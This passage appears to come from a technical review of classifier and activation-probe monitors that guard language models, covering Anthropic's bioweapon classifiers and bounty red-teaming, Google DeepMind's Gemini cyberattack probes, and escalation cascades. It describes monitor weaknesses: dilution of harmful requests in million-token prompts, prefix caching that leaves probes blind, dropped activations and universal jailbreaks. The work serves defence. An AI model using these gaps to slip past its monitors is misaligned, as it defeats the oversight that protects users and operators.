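Four attacks on the last-generation system got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, but none on the production system did. No attack on the two-stage cascade in the bounty programme matched an unguarded model's detail on all eight questions. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss weaknesses that more capable attackers would find.

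In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had attacked three generations of its production biological-weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions as its human bounty programmes. The system beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. The failure rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker with good automated tools could achieve, though they remain useful for comparing the four systems.

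Researchers have given reasons for expecting probes to be either more or less robust than separate classifiers. Anthropic argues in its announcement that an attacker can trick Claude's final output more easily than its internal activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. They also pointed out that an attacker who gets past a weak first stage never faces the stronger one. The red-teaming of the production system is the only test here in which people directly attacked a probe-based system, and it produced one failure.

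Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it had changed its classifiers repeatedly to make them more robust and reduce costs, and that it generally runs a dedicated bounty before a significant change. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, but fixing those it had found privately had taken longer than it hoped. It had also planned to run asynchronous monitors, but gave them lower priority because their results had not been useful enough to act on.

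A monitor also has to run on all the traffic it is supposed to protect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging of flagged exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

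## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and the problem of long inputs

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect people asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues published tests of the method in January 2026, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes in the study read only the prompt. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and some probes that worked well on short prompts missed nearly every attack in very long ones.

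### Data and error measure

The probes monitored Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful cyberattack requests are hard to detect because they resemble defensive security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming. The researchers trained the probes on 1,928 prompts from the cyberattack set, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 longer conversations, so almost all the training inputs were short. They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, which also consisted of short prompts.

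The researchers then tested the probes on nine datasets, each of which differed in some way from the training data. For example, the ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, while the ordinary test prompts came from another and were all about coding. To make long prompts, the researchers combined a request with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request was at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

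The other attack sets contained short attacks, conversations that became malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Two sets of "hard negatives" contained harmless security questions, such as how a well-known breach happened.

The overall error is a weighted average of the error rates e_i on the nine sets:

error = Σ w_i·e_i / Σ w_i

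False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic count more than misses because real attacks are very rare and Google wants to flag almost no ordinary users.

The nine weights add up to 129, so missing every long attack would add only 5/129, or 3.9 percentage points, to a monitor's error. A monitor can therefore have a fairly low overall error and still miss almost every attack of one kind.

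### How averaging dilutes a short attack

The simplest probe in the study scores every token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

Suppose harmful tokens score +4, ordinary tokens score −2, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A harmful passage of 100 tokens in a 200-token prompt gives an average of

(100 × 4 + 100 × (−2)) / 200 = +1

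so the probe flags it. The same passage in a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives

(100 × 4 + 899,900 × (−2)) / 900,000 = −1.9993

A harmless prompt of that length would score −2. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the scores of ordinary prompts vary by far more than 0.0007.

An attention probe reduces this problem by learning which tokens matter. It gives each token j an attention score s_j as well as a harm score v_j, and calculates

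A = Σ exp(s_j)·v_j / Σ exp(s_j)

This is one "head", and the study's standard version adds up ten of them, each with its own learned weights. Before scoring, a small two-layer network reduces each token's activations to 100 numbers. If Gemini had 4,096 activations per layer, the whole probe would have about 420,000 weights, which would take up 0.8 MB at 2 bytes each.

Suppose the harmful tokens in the example have attention scores 8 higher than the ordinary ones, so each counts e⁸, or about 2,981, times as much. In the 200-token prompt, the harmful passage gets 99.97% of the total weight. In the 900,000-token prompt, it gets only 25%, because there are so many ordinary tokens, and the probe's score is

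0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−2) = −0.5

The probe misses the attack. In the study, the attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones.

### Maxima and rolling windows

The researchers' MultiMax probe avoids dilution completely because it takes the highest harm score from each head across all tokens, then adds those scores together. In the example, the harmful passage scores +4 however long the prompt is.

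However, a longer prompt also contains more ordinary tokens, any of which could produce a high score. If each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.05% for a 500-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

When the researchers trained a probe with ordinary attention but ran it with the MultiMax rule, it missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The same kind of probe run with ordinary attention missed 87.9% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged no long harmless prompts. A probe both trained and run with the MultiMax rule did better, missing 0.4% of the long attacks and wrongly flagging 7.8% of the long harmless prompts.

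As a compromise, a rolling-mean probe calculates the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. If one ordinary token scores +6 and its nine neighbours score −2, the average with equal weights is −1.2, so the probe raises no alarm. Ten harmful tokens in a row still score +4. The protection against false alarms is weaker if the probe gives the high-scoring ordinary token most of the weight in its window.

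Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments after seeing the test results. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
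| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.01% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-mean probe (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
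| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

A probe that scores text in windows of ten or more tokens can still raise a false alarm over a few technical terms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in conversations about biology and chemistry. During training, their probe averages its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so a single suspicious window is not enough to produce a high score. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a harmful passage of 23 tokens can still fill all eight.

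At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. The gain was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations. The weapons-related conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, so these results don't show how the method would work on prompts 300 times as long.

### Probes compared with language models

The researchers also prompted three Gemini models to classify the same inputs. The selected probe had an overall error of 2.64%, compared with 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for Flash-Lite, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. A separate Gemini monitor has to process the whole input again, even if it is a million tokens long.

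The published weights and error rates don't reproduce these totals. Applying the formula to the nine rates gives 3.1% for Flash, 4.1% for Pro, 4.2% for the selected probe and 6.7% for Flash-Lite. The order is the same, but the paper's totals probably involve a step it doesn't describe.

The ranking also depends on the weight given to misses. In an earlier analysis, the researchers used a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the selected design had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But with thresholds set for those weights, the design missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories. The researchers changed the weights because miss rates were so high.

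With the final weights, the selected probe was better than Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% of the jailbreaks compared with 8.7% for Flash. Flash was much better when the malicious purpose was less explicit. The probe missed 42.5% of attacks rewritten as stories and 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 20.7% and 13.5%.

The probe also wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, compared with 0.3% for Flash. On a service with 10 million such prompts a day, the probe would raise 70,000 false flags and Flash would raise 30,000.

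Long inputs are also a problem when the monitor is a full language model, as Flash-Lite's 55% miss rate shows. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models on short harmful texts placed inside harmless Wikipedia text. Average recall fell by about 50 percentage points as the total length rose from about 250 words to 32,000.

They also filled the long input with copies of the harmful text to test whether length alone caused the drop in recall. Recall fell by 18 points with the copies and by 51 with harmless text, so dilution explains most of the loss. One of their remedies, which resembles a rolling window, divides the text into chunks and has the guard check each one separately.

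Larger models have the same weakness at greater lengths. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, missed dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts. Such transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens.

### Deferring uncertain cases to Gemini

The probe and Flash make different mistakes, so a cascade that sends Flash only the prompts with intermediate probe scores can be more accurate than either alone.

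Suppose the probe is wrong on 26 of 1,000 prompts and Flash is wrong on 20. The cascade sends Flash the 80 prompts with middling probe scores, which include 20 of the probe's errors. If Flash gets 8 of those 80 wrong, the cascade makes 14 errors in total, because the probe's other 6 errors remain. Sending more prompts to Flash could increase this number, because Flash would start to replace confident, correct answers from the probe with wrong ones.

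Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern. The cascade with the lowest error deferred about 8% of cases to Flash, and deferring more increased the error. This cascade costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, if deferred prompts are of average length. A cascade could also achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

The 8% figure is uncertain because an appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade. Kramár and colleagues kept both figures in a later version of the paper. They also compared thresholds on the test data, which makes the best cascade look somewhat better than it would on new data. They considered this a minor problem because they varied only one setting.

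The error bars are wide, and those of most cascades and single monitors overlap. The bars also measure different things for probes and language models. The researchers trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting weights and kept the one that did best on the validation data. A probe's error bar shows how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated this process with another 100 copies. The bars for Flash, a language model, show only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts, which the probes' bars leave out.

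The evidence that rolling means are better than the older designs is much stronger. In repeated simulations of the selection process, the selected design beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time and the averaged linear probe every time. It is less certain that the selected probe is worse than Flash or that the cascade is better.

Every monitor in the study missed some of the known jailbreaks, usually more than 1% of them. Kramár and colleagues also write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

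### Memory for training on long inputs

Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. Its overall error was 2.38%, slightly below the selected probe's. But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because of the memory needed for activations.

At 8,192 bytes per token (4,096 activations of 2 bytes each), one layer produces about 8 GB for a prompt of a million tokens. A thousand prompts of 900,000 tokens would take 7.4 terabytes. By comparison, the 3,175 training examples would take only 26 GB if they averaged 1,000 tokens. (Google has not published the number of activations in Gemini's layers, so these figures are illustrative.)

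The activations from long inputs did not fit in the memory of Google's AI processors, even on large clusters. The researchers had to keep moving data in and out of memory during training, and wrote software that made the processors about five times as productive. They also had to spread the evaluation on long prompts over many ordinary processors.

Saving activations from every layer multiplies the storage needed by the number of layers. Kramár and colleagues use a single layer halfway through the model and recommend saving its activations to disk so that researchers can try many probe designs on the same data. Anthropic's researchers, whose probe reads every layer, recommend recomputing the activations during training instead.

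Storage becomes a problem in smaller projects too. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports about 3 terabytes of stored data, mostly activations, from experiments on openly available models. Saving the activations slowed text generation substantially, and the local runs took weeks to months.

A company trains a probe far less often than it runs one, so a 22-fold increase in training cost may be acceptable for a final version. It is a bigger obstacle to research that involves training thousands of probes. The researchers tested about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The best design had an overall error of 2.53% and also relied on maxima. It was trained on short data, but the search used results on long prompts to choose between designs, so its success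 on long prompts is not purely due to generalising from short ones.

### Running an attention probe with constant memory

Once a probe is in use, it does not need to store activations, even for a million-token prompt. The attention formula seems to require every token's scores at once, because each new token changes the relative weight of all the earlier ones. But two running sums are enough. After n tokens, let

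N_n = Σ exp(s_j)·v_j  and  Z_n = Σ exp(s_j)

The probe's output for one head is A_n = N_n/Z_n. When the next token arrives, the server adds one term to each sum:

N_(n+1) = N_n + exp(s_(n+1))·v_(n+1)

Z_(n+1) = Z_n + exp(s_(n+1))

It can then discard the token's activations. Kramár and colleagues rewrite this as an update to the output itself. Since N_n = Z_n·A_n and Z_n = Z_(n+1) − exp(s_(n+1)), dividing the first sum by Z_(n+1) gives

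A_(n+1) = A_n + β·(v_(n+1) − A_n), where β = exp(s_(n+1))/Z_(n+1)

The output moves a fraction β of the way from its old value to the new token's harm score, where β is the new token's share of the total weight. Suppose the first token has s = 0 and v = −2, so Z = 1 and A = −2. If the second has s = 2 and v = 4, then Z = 1 + 7.39 = 8.39, β = 0.88 and A = −2 + 0.88 × 6 = 3.3. Recomputing the average over both tokens gives the same answer.

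exp(s) becomes too large for a 32-bit floating-point number when s reaches about 89. The server therefore stores the logarithm of Z, which stays small, and calculates β as exp(s_(n+1) − log Z_(n+1)).

Each head stores only two numbers, so ten heads need 80 bytes at 4 bytes per number, regardless of prompt length. A MultiMax probe stores one number per head, its highest score so far. A rolling-mean probe stores both scores for the last ten tokens in each head, which is 200 numbers across ten heads, plus the highest result so far, for a total under 1 KB. Total computation grows in proportion to prompt length because the probe processes each token once.

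### What serving software adds

The probe's arithmetic takes very little time, but getting the activations out of the serving software can take much longer. A graphics processor runs many short operations to produce each token, and starting them one by one adds a delay. *CoRun* (2026) explains that serving software avoids this delay with CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of operations that the processor replays after a single command. The usual way to read activations is with a hook, a piece of Python code attached to a layer. Hooks do not run during a replay, so monitoring tools often turn the graphs off.

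*ProbeX*, an open-source project, measured the effect with one request running at a time. Turning off the graphs increased the time per output token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang, two widely used serving programs. When the developers instead included the copying of activations in the recorded graph, the added time was about 0%.

The slowdown is smaller when the processor handles many requests at once, because the requests share the delay from starting each operation. *vLLM-Lens*, a research tool that uses hooks, was about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it saved one layer's activations for every token of 1,000 answers.

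Moving activations from the graphics processor to the main processor is another bottleneck. At 8,192 bytes per token in each layer, a server processing 50,000 tokens a second would have to move 0.4 GB a second for one layer and about 25 GB a second for 60, which is close to the limit of many connections between the two processors. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, reduced the delay by copying activations into a reserved area of graphics memory and moving them out in the background. Their method slowed offline processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and live serving by about 6% on average. A probe that runs on the graphics processor avoids most of this transfer because it only has to send its score to the main processor.

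A blocking probe can also delay users whose prompts it is not checking, because serving software processes many users' requests together in a batch. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) notes that if vLLM waits for a probe on one request, it holds up every request in the batch. The added delay depends on how many layers and tokens the probe reads and how long it takes on each, not on the size of the main model. vLLM also schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token usually appears after a probe signals a stop.

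The same software can run probes asynchronously, with a queue of waiting activations for each request. If a probe falls behind and the queue fills, the operator can slow the model down or discard some activations. By default, the software discards the oldest ones, so the user sees no delay, but the probe may never process the activations from a harmful passage.

Reused prefixes are a more serious problem for long inputs. When several requests start with the same text, such as a long codebase that a user repeatedly asks about, the server can reuse the KV cache from the first request. It then skips the calculations for the reused tokens, so it produces no activations for the probe to read. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), vLLM reuses the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default.

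In *ProbeX*'s tests, the server recomputed only the last token of a fully cached prompt. A probe that reads only the last token worked normally, but monitors that read earlier tokens were "94.4% blind" on requests that shared a beginning. Forcing the server to recompute everything restored the activations but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

Reading only the last token is also fast. IBM's *vLLM Hook* takes the same time to extract it regardless of prompt length. But this may reduce detection, since EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* cites earlier work in which last-token probes did worse than every method that combined scores from several tokens.

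The running sums could allow a solution that uses fewer resources, though none of these studies tests it. The sums for a shared prefix depend only on its tokens, so the server could calculate them once and store them with the KV cache. An attention probe would add 80 bytes to each block, while 16 tokens of cache take about 500 KB even in a model as small as Llama Guard 3-1B. When a new request reused the block, the probe could continue from the stored sums. The operator would have to discard the stored sums whenever it updated the probe.

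Another option is to run the text through the model again later, on other hardware. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors worked almost as well on activations rebuilt from the exact text as on the originals. Changing the chat format or adding a system prompt before rebuilding the activations made the monitors only slightly worse. These monitors were larger than a typical probe and were tested only for sycophancy and prompt injection. Replaying the text also takes another full pass through the main model, which uses up most of the computation a probe would save on the replayed inputs.

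## Choosing which inputs get the expensive check

The Gemini cascade sends Flash the prompts with middling probe scores, while Claude Code's cascade sends its second stage every action that the first stage would block. These are two ways to allocate a limited number of expensive checks. In general, one monitor gives every input x a score p(x) between 0 and 1, and a more expensive monitor can give it a second score, e(x). The operator can run the expensive monitor on only a share b of the inputs, and has to choose them before seeing any of its scores. The system uses e(x) or a mix of both scores for the chosen inputs, and p(x) for the rest. The aim is to make as few errors as possible within this limit.

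### Three escalation rules

An operator can escalate the most suspicious inputs, those the lightweight monitor classifies with the least certainty, or those on which the resource-intensive monitor is most likely to correct an error.

Escalating the most suspicious inputs to a more compute-intensive monitor suits a system that blocks whatever it flags, because that monitor can clear harmless inputs before the system blocks them. But this approach misses bad inputs that the lightweight monitor gives a low suspicion score, since they are never escalated.

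Escalating the most uncertain inputs has a simple mathematical justification. If p(x) is an accurate probability and the threshold is 0.5, the cheap monitor's decision is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Suppose the expensive monitor is wrong on a share ε of inputs, whichever ones it receives. Escalating x then avoids, on average,

min(p, 1 − p) − ε

errors, which is largest at p = 0.5. If misses are worse than false alarms, the most useful inputs to escalate have lower scores. For example, if one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the operator should flag anything above 0.1, and inputs near 0.1 benefit most from a second check.

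This reasoning fails if the cheap scores are not accurate probabilities, or if the expensive monitor is much better on some inputs than on others. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, propose ranking inputs by their delegation value instead:

v = P_e(y) − P_p(y)

Here y is the correct answer, and P_e(y) and P_p(y) are the probabilities that the expensive and cheap monitors give it. Replacing the cheap score with the expensive one moves the result towards the correct answer if v is positive and away from it if v is negative.

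The rules can choose quite different inputs. In this invented example, five of ten inputs are bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the operator can run the expensive check on at most three of them.

| Input | Truth | Cheap score | Expensive score | Delegation value | Rules that escalate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 | Most suspicious |
| B | Bad | 0.93 | 0.95 | +0.02 | Most suspicious |
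| C | Good | 0.85 | 0.10 | +0.75 | Most suspicious, highest value |
| D | Good | 0.62 | 0.85 | −0.23 | None |
| E | Bad | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 | Most uncertain |
| F | Bad | 0.45 | 0.90 | +0.45 | Most uncertain, highest value |
| G | Good | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.15 | Most uncertain |
| H | Good | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 | None |
| I | Bad | 0.08 | 0.95 | +0.87 | Highest value |
| J | Good | 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.01 | None |

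The cheap monitor alone makes four errors. It misses F and I and wrongly flags C and D. If the expensive score replaces the cheap one, the results are:

- Escalating the most suspicious inputs clears C and leaves three errors. Two of the three checks go to A and B, which the cheap monitor already had right.
- Escalating the most uncertain inputs catches F but creates a false alarm on G, so there are still four errors.
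- Escalating the inputs with the highest delegation value corrects C, F and I. The only remaining error is D, which both monitors get wrong.

Running the expensive monitor on all ten inputs would leave two errors, one more than three well-chosen checks.

Averaging the two scores for the uncertain inputs would give G a score of 0.475, below the threshold, so three errors would remain instead of four. But averaging would also halve every useful correction, leaving input I at 0.515, barely high enough to be flagged.

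The delegation-value rule has an unfair advantage in this example because calculating v requires both the correct answer and the expensive check's score. In deployment, the operator has to predict v from something that takes less computation to obtain.

### Uncertain cases in high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested the uncertainty rule on conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those involving medical or investment advice. The probe was meant to find conversations that needed further review, since a high-stakes conversation is not necessarily malicious.

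The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o. When they asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could classify correctly.

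The six test sets, one of them synthetic, contained 6,461 examples from other sources, including medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probes, which read one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language-model monitors with about 8 to 12 billion parameters.

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe uses about a million times less compute than a language model, and the operation counts support this. The probe multiplies each token's 8,192 activations by two learned vectors, which takes about 33,000 operations. A language model with 12 billion parameters needs about 24 billion operations per token, roughly 730,000 times as many.

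The probe did less well at a strict threshold, detecting 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using the probe as a first filter, where a false-positive rate of 20 to 40% might be acceptable.

The combined monitor ranked all the conversations by probe score, sent the k% closest to the median to a language model, and then averaged the two scores. This worked more consistently than escalating the conversations with the highest or lowest probe scores. Averaging also worked more consistently than replacing the probe's score with the language model's or taking the higher of the two.

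Combining the first stage with the language model usually gave a higher AUROC than the language model alone for the same compute, or the same AUROC for a half to a third of the compute. For example, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor did as well when it checked only the most uncertain 40% of conversations as when it checked all of them. The first stage used a million times less compute than the language model, but total compute fell only by a factor of two to three because nearly all of it went to the escalated cases.

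A fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters had a lower AUROC than the probe, but the two together did better than either one alone, probably because they made different errors, as Anthropic's probe and classifier did. However, adding the probe did not improve on the best AUROC of the strongest monitor, Llama 3.3 itself with a carefully written prompt, though the cascade came close with much less compute.

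These results probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary traffic. GPT-4o labelled the test sets as well as the training data, and the researchers discarded conversations whose stakes it rated ambiguous. Human reviewers largely agreed with the remaining labels, but a deployed monitor can't discard the ambiguous cases.

The researchers also balanced every test set so that half the conversations were high-stakes. The median score therefore lies close to the boundary between the classes, which makes it a sensible place to look for uncertain cases. If only 1% of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the 1,000 closest to the median would rank between about 4,500th and 5,500th, and nearly all of them would be low-stakes. An operator would need to center the rule on the decision threshold instead. The most suspicious and most uncertain inputs would also overlap heavily in such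 traffic, because few inputs would score above the threshold.

An uncertainty rule also misses the probe's confident errors, because it sends an input to the expensive monitor only if the probe's score falls in the middle. The probe marked a harmless message as high-stakes because it mentioned an emergency exit, and gave lower scores to dangerous requests phrased as jokes or placed after a harmless request.

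More training data from the deployment setting can reduce these errors. Adding 32 labelled examples from the test sources improved the probe significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 monitor.

### Predicting whether a second opinion will help

Pona and colleagues found real examples of both kinds of wasted opportunity. In one, the probe correctly gave a low-stakes doctor's report on a wrist scan a score of 0.051. The uncertainty rule still escalated the report because that score was close to the batch median, and the expensive model then wrongly rated it high-stakes. In the other, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was confidently wrong, so the uncertainty rule never sent the request to the expensive model, which would have rated it correctly.

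The Calibrate-Then-Delegate method adds another small probe that predicts the delegation value, v. To train it, the developer runs both monitors on labelled examples and calculates v for each. The probe then learns to predict v from the monitored model's activations. In use, the system escalates an input if the predicted value d(x) is above a threshold λ.

A single threshold also lets the system decide on each input as it arrives. The rule McKenzie and colleagues used has to rank a batch of inputs, which is awkward for a blocking monitor.

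#### Keeping escalations within the budget

The developer still has to choose the threshold λ so that the system does not escalate too many inputs. Picking a threshold that escalated exactly 20% of a sample is risky, because it could easily escalate 22% of new traffic. Pona and colleagues use a statistical test to leave a suitable margin.

Let α be the maximum share of inputs the operator can afford to escalate, and δ the acceptable chance of choosing a threshold that exceeds it. The procedure has four steps:

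1. Make a list of possible thresholds, and use one part of the held-out data to remove any that another threshold matches or beats on both escalation rate and detection.
2. Start with the highest remaining threshold, which escalates the fewest inputs, and count how many of n separate examples it escalates. Call this number k.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer escalations if the true rate were α. If this is at most δ, accept the threshold and test the next lower one. Otherwise stop.
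4. Choose the accepted threshold with the best detection on the data from the first step.

Because the procedure stops at the first failure, testing many thresholds does not raise the overall chance of error above δ. The guarantee holds for any sample size, but a small sample requires a larger margin. The researchers had about 555 examples. With α = 20% and δ = 10%, a threshold could escalate at most 98 of them, or 17.7%, to pass. With ten times as many examples, the limit would be 19.3%.

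Across 500 random splits of the data, with a budget of 30% and δ = 10%, the chosen threshold exceeded the budget in 3.0% of trials with a strong expensive monitor and 4.0% with a weak one. Without the first step, it did so in 8.6% and 6.6% of trials. All four rates were within the 10% that δ allows.

The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. A new group of users or a wave of attacks could push escalations over budget. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a server could still receive more escalations in a busy minute than it can process. Counting escalations requires no labels, so an operator could easily repeat that test on recent traffic.

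The same procedure can guarantee a minimum accuracy instead of a limit on how many inputs get the expensive check. When Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy with δ = 10%, the chosen policy fell short in 5.6% of trials. Choosing a threshold by its observed accuracy, without a statistical test, fell short in 43.6%. But the guaranteed policies escalated 45.2% of inputs on average instead of 20.8%, and in about a third of trials no threshold passed the test.

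#### Results on four datasets

Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, with probes on a much smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The strong expensive monitor was Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. With a budget of 35%, the method's AUROC was 4.0 points higher than the uncertainty rule's, and its accuracy was 2.8 points higher.

The next table shows which inputs each method escalated at a 20% budget. The averages are of delegation values, so a higher number means the expensive monitor helped more.

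| Dataset | Average value, all inputs | Share escalated by predicted value | Their average value | Share escalated by uncertainty | Their average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about harm (Anthropic HH) | +0.238 | 31.8% | +0.470 | 11.4% | +0.485 |
| Clinical notes (MTSamples) | +0.102 | 8.0% | +0.381 | 14.5% | +0.122 |
| Doctor–patient dialogue (MTS-Dialog) | +0.140 | 31.5% | +0.253 | 11.3% | +0.334 |
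| Use of software tools (ToolACE) | +0.093 | 7.5% | +0.302 | 35.3% | +0.163 |

The uncertainty rule used many of its checks on tool use, where the expensive monitor helped least. Selecting inputs by predicted value moved most of those checks to conversations about harm, where the monitor helped most, although the probe had no information about which dataset an input came from.

Another test used the 1-billion-parameter Llama as the expensive monitor. Llama was worse than the probe on average in all four datasets, but the method still found inputs in each one where Llama helped. At a budget of 35%, the method beat the uncertainty rule by 4.4 points in AUROC and 6.6 in accuracy. At 80%, it escalated only about 35% of inputs because more checks brought no benefit, while the uncertainty rule used the full budget and did worse.

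With this weak monitor, averaging the scores of uncertain inputs left performance close to that of the probe alone, so a weaker second monitor doesn't always help, even with averaging. McKenzie and colleagues found a clear benefit from a model of the same size, but they had fine-tuned it for the task.

Part of the delegation-value probe's advantage may come from better training data. It was trained on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four datasets as the test, while the safety probe was trained only on synthetic conversations. McKenzie and colleagues had shown that far fewer such examples could improve a safety probe. A fairer comparison would train the safety probe on those examples too, then apply the uncertainty rule.

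Predicting the delegation value is also difficult. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.33 for the strong monitor and 0.57 for the weak one, where 1 would be perfect. Whenever the expensive monitor changes substantially, the developer also has to rerun it on the training examples and retrain the probe.

### Adding terms to the probe itself

The expensive check can be an extension of the first check rather than a separate model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) introduces the truncated polynomial classifier, which starts as an ordinary probe and adds more complicated calculations only for inputs whose classification remains uncertain.

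A linear probe adds up weighted activations, so it can't represent a case in which two activations indicate harm only when both are high. A second-order term can, because it multiplies pairs of activations. Higher-order terms multiply three or more.

Giving every pair its own weight would take about 29 million weights for a model with 5,376 activations per layer, such as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Oldfield and colleagues instead use 64 learned directions u_r for each order k. With z as the prompt's average activations, the classifier's score up to order n is

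s_n = w₀ + w·z + Σ (k = 2 to n) Σ (r = 1 to 64) λ_kr · (u_kr · z)^k

Each additional order of the polynomial then needs about 344,000 weights, 64 times as many as the linear probe. The researchers trained one order at a time and froze the earlier ones, so each shorter version also works as a classifier. When they trained only the complete polynomial, the shorter versions were unreliable.

The system converts the linear score to a probability and stops if the result is below τ or above 1 − τ. Suppose τ = 0.1, so the thresholds are 10% and 90%. A prompt with a score of −3 has a probability of 4.7%, so the system accepts it immediately. A prompt with a score of 1.5 has a probability of 82%, so the system calculates the second-order term. If this adds 1.0, the probability rises to 92% and the system flags the prompt. If the probability is still between the thresholds, the system calculates the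 next term, up to the fifth order.

On a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, this procedure was about as accurate as the full polynomial and used only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe. Each extra order has far more weights than the linear probe, so average compute can stay this low only if nearly all prompts stop at the first step. If 1% went on to the second order, the average number of weights used would rise by 64%.

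However, the absolute savings in computation are tiny. The full polynomial has about 1.4 million weights and runs once per prompt, so it takes about 3 million operations. Gemma 3 needs about 54 billion operations for a single token. An operator could run every term on every prompt without noticeably increasing total computation, unless it ran a very large number of such classifiers.

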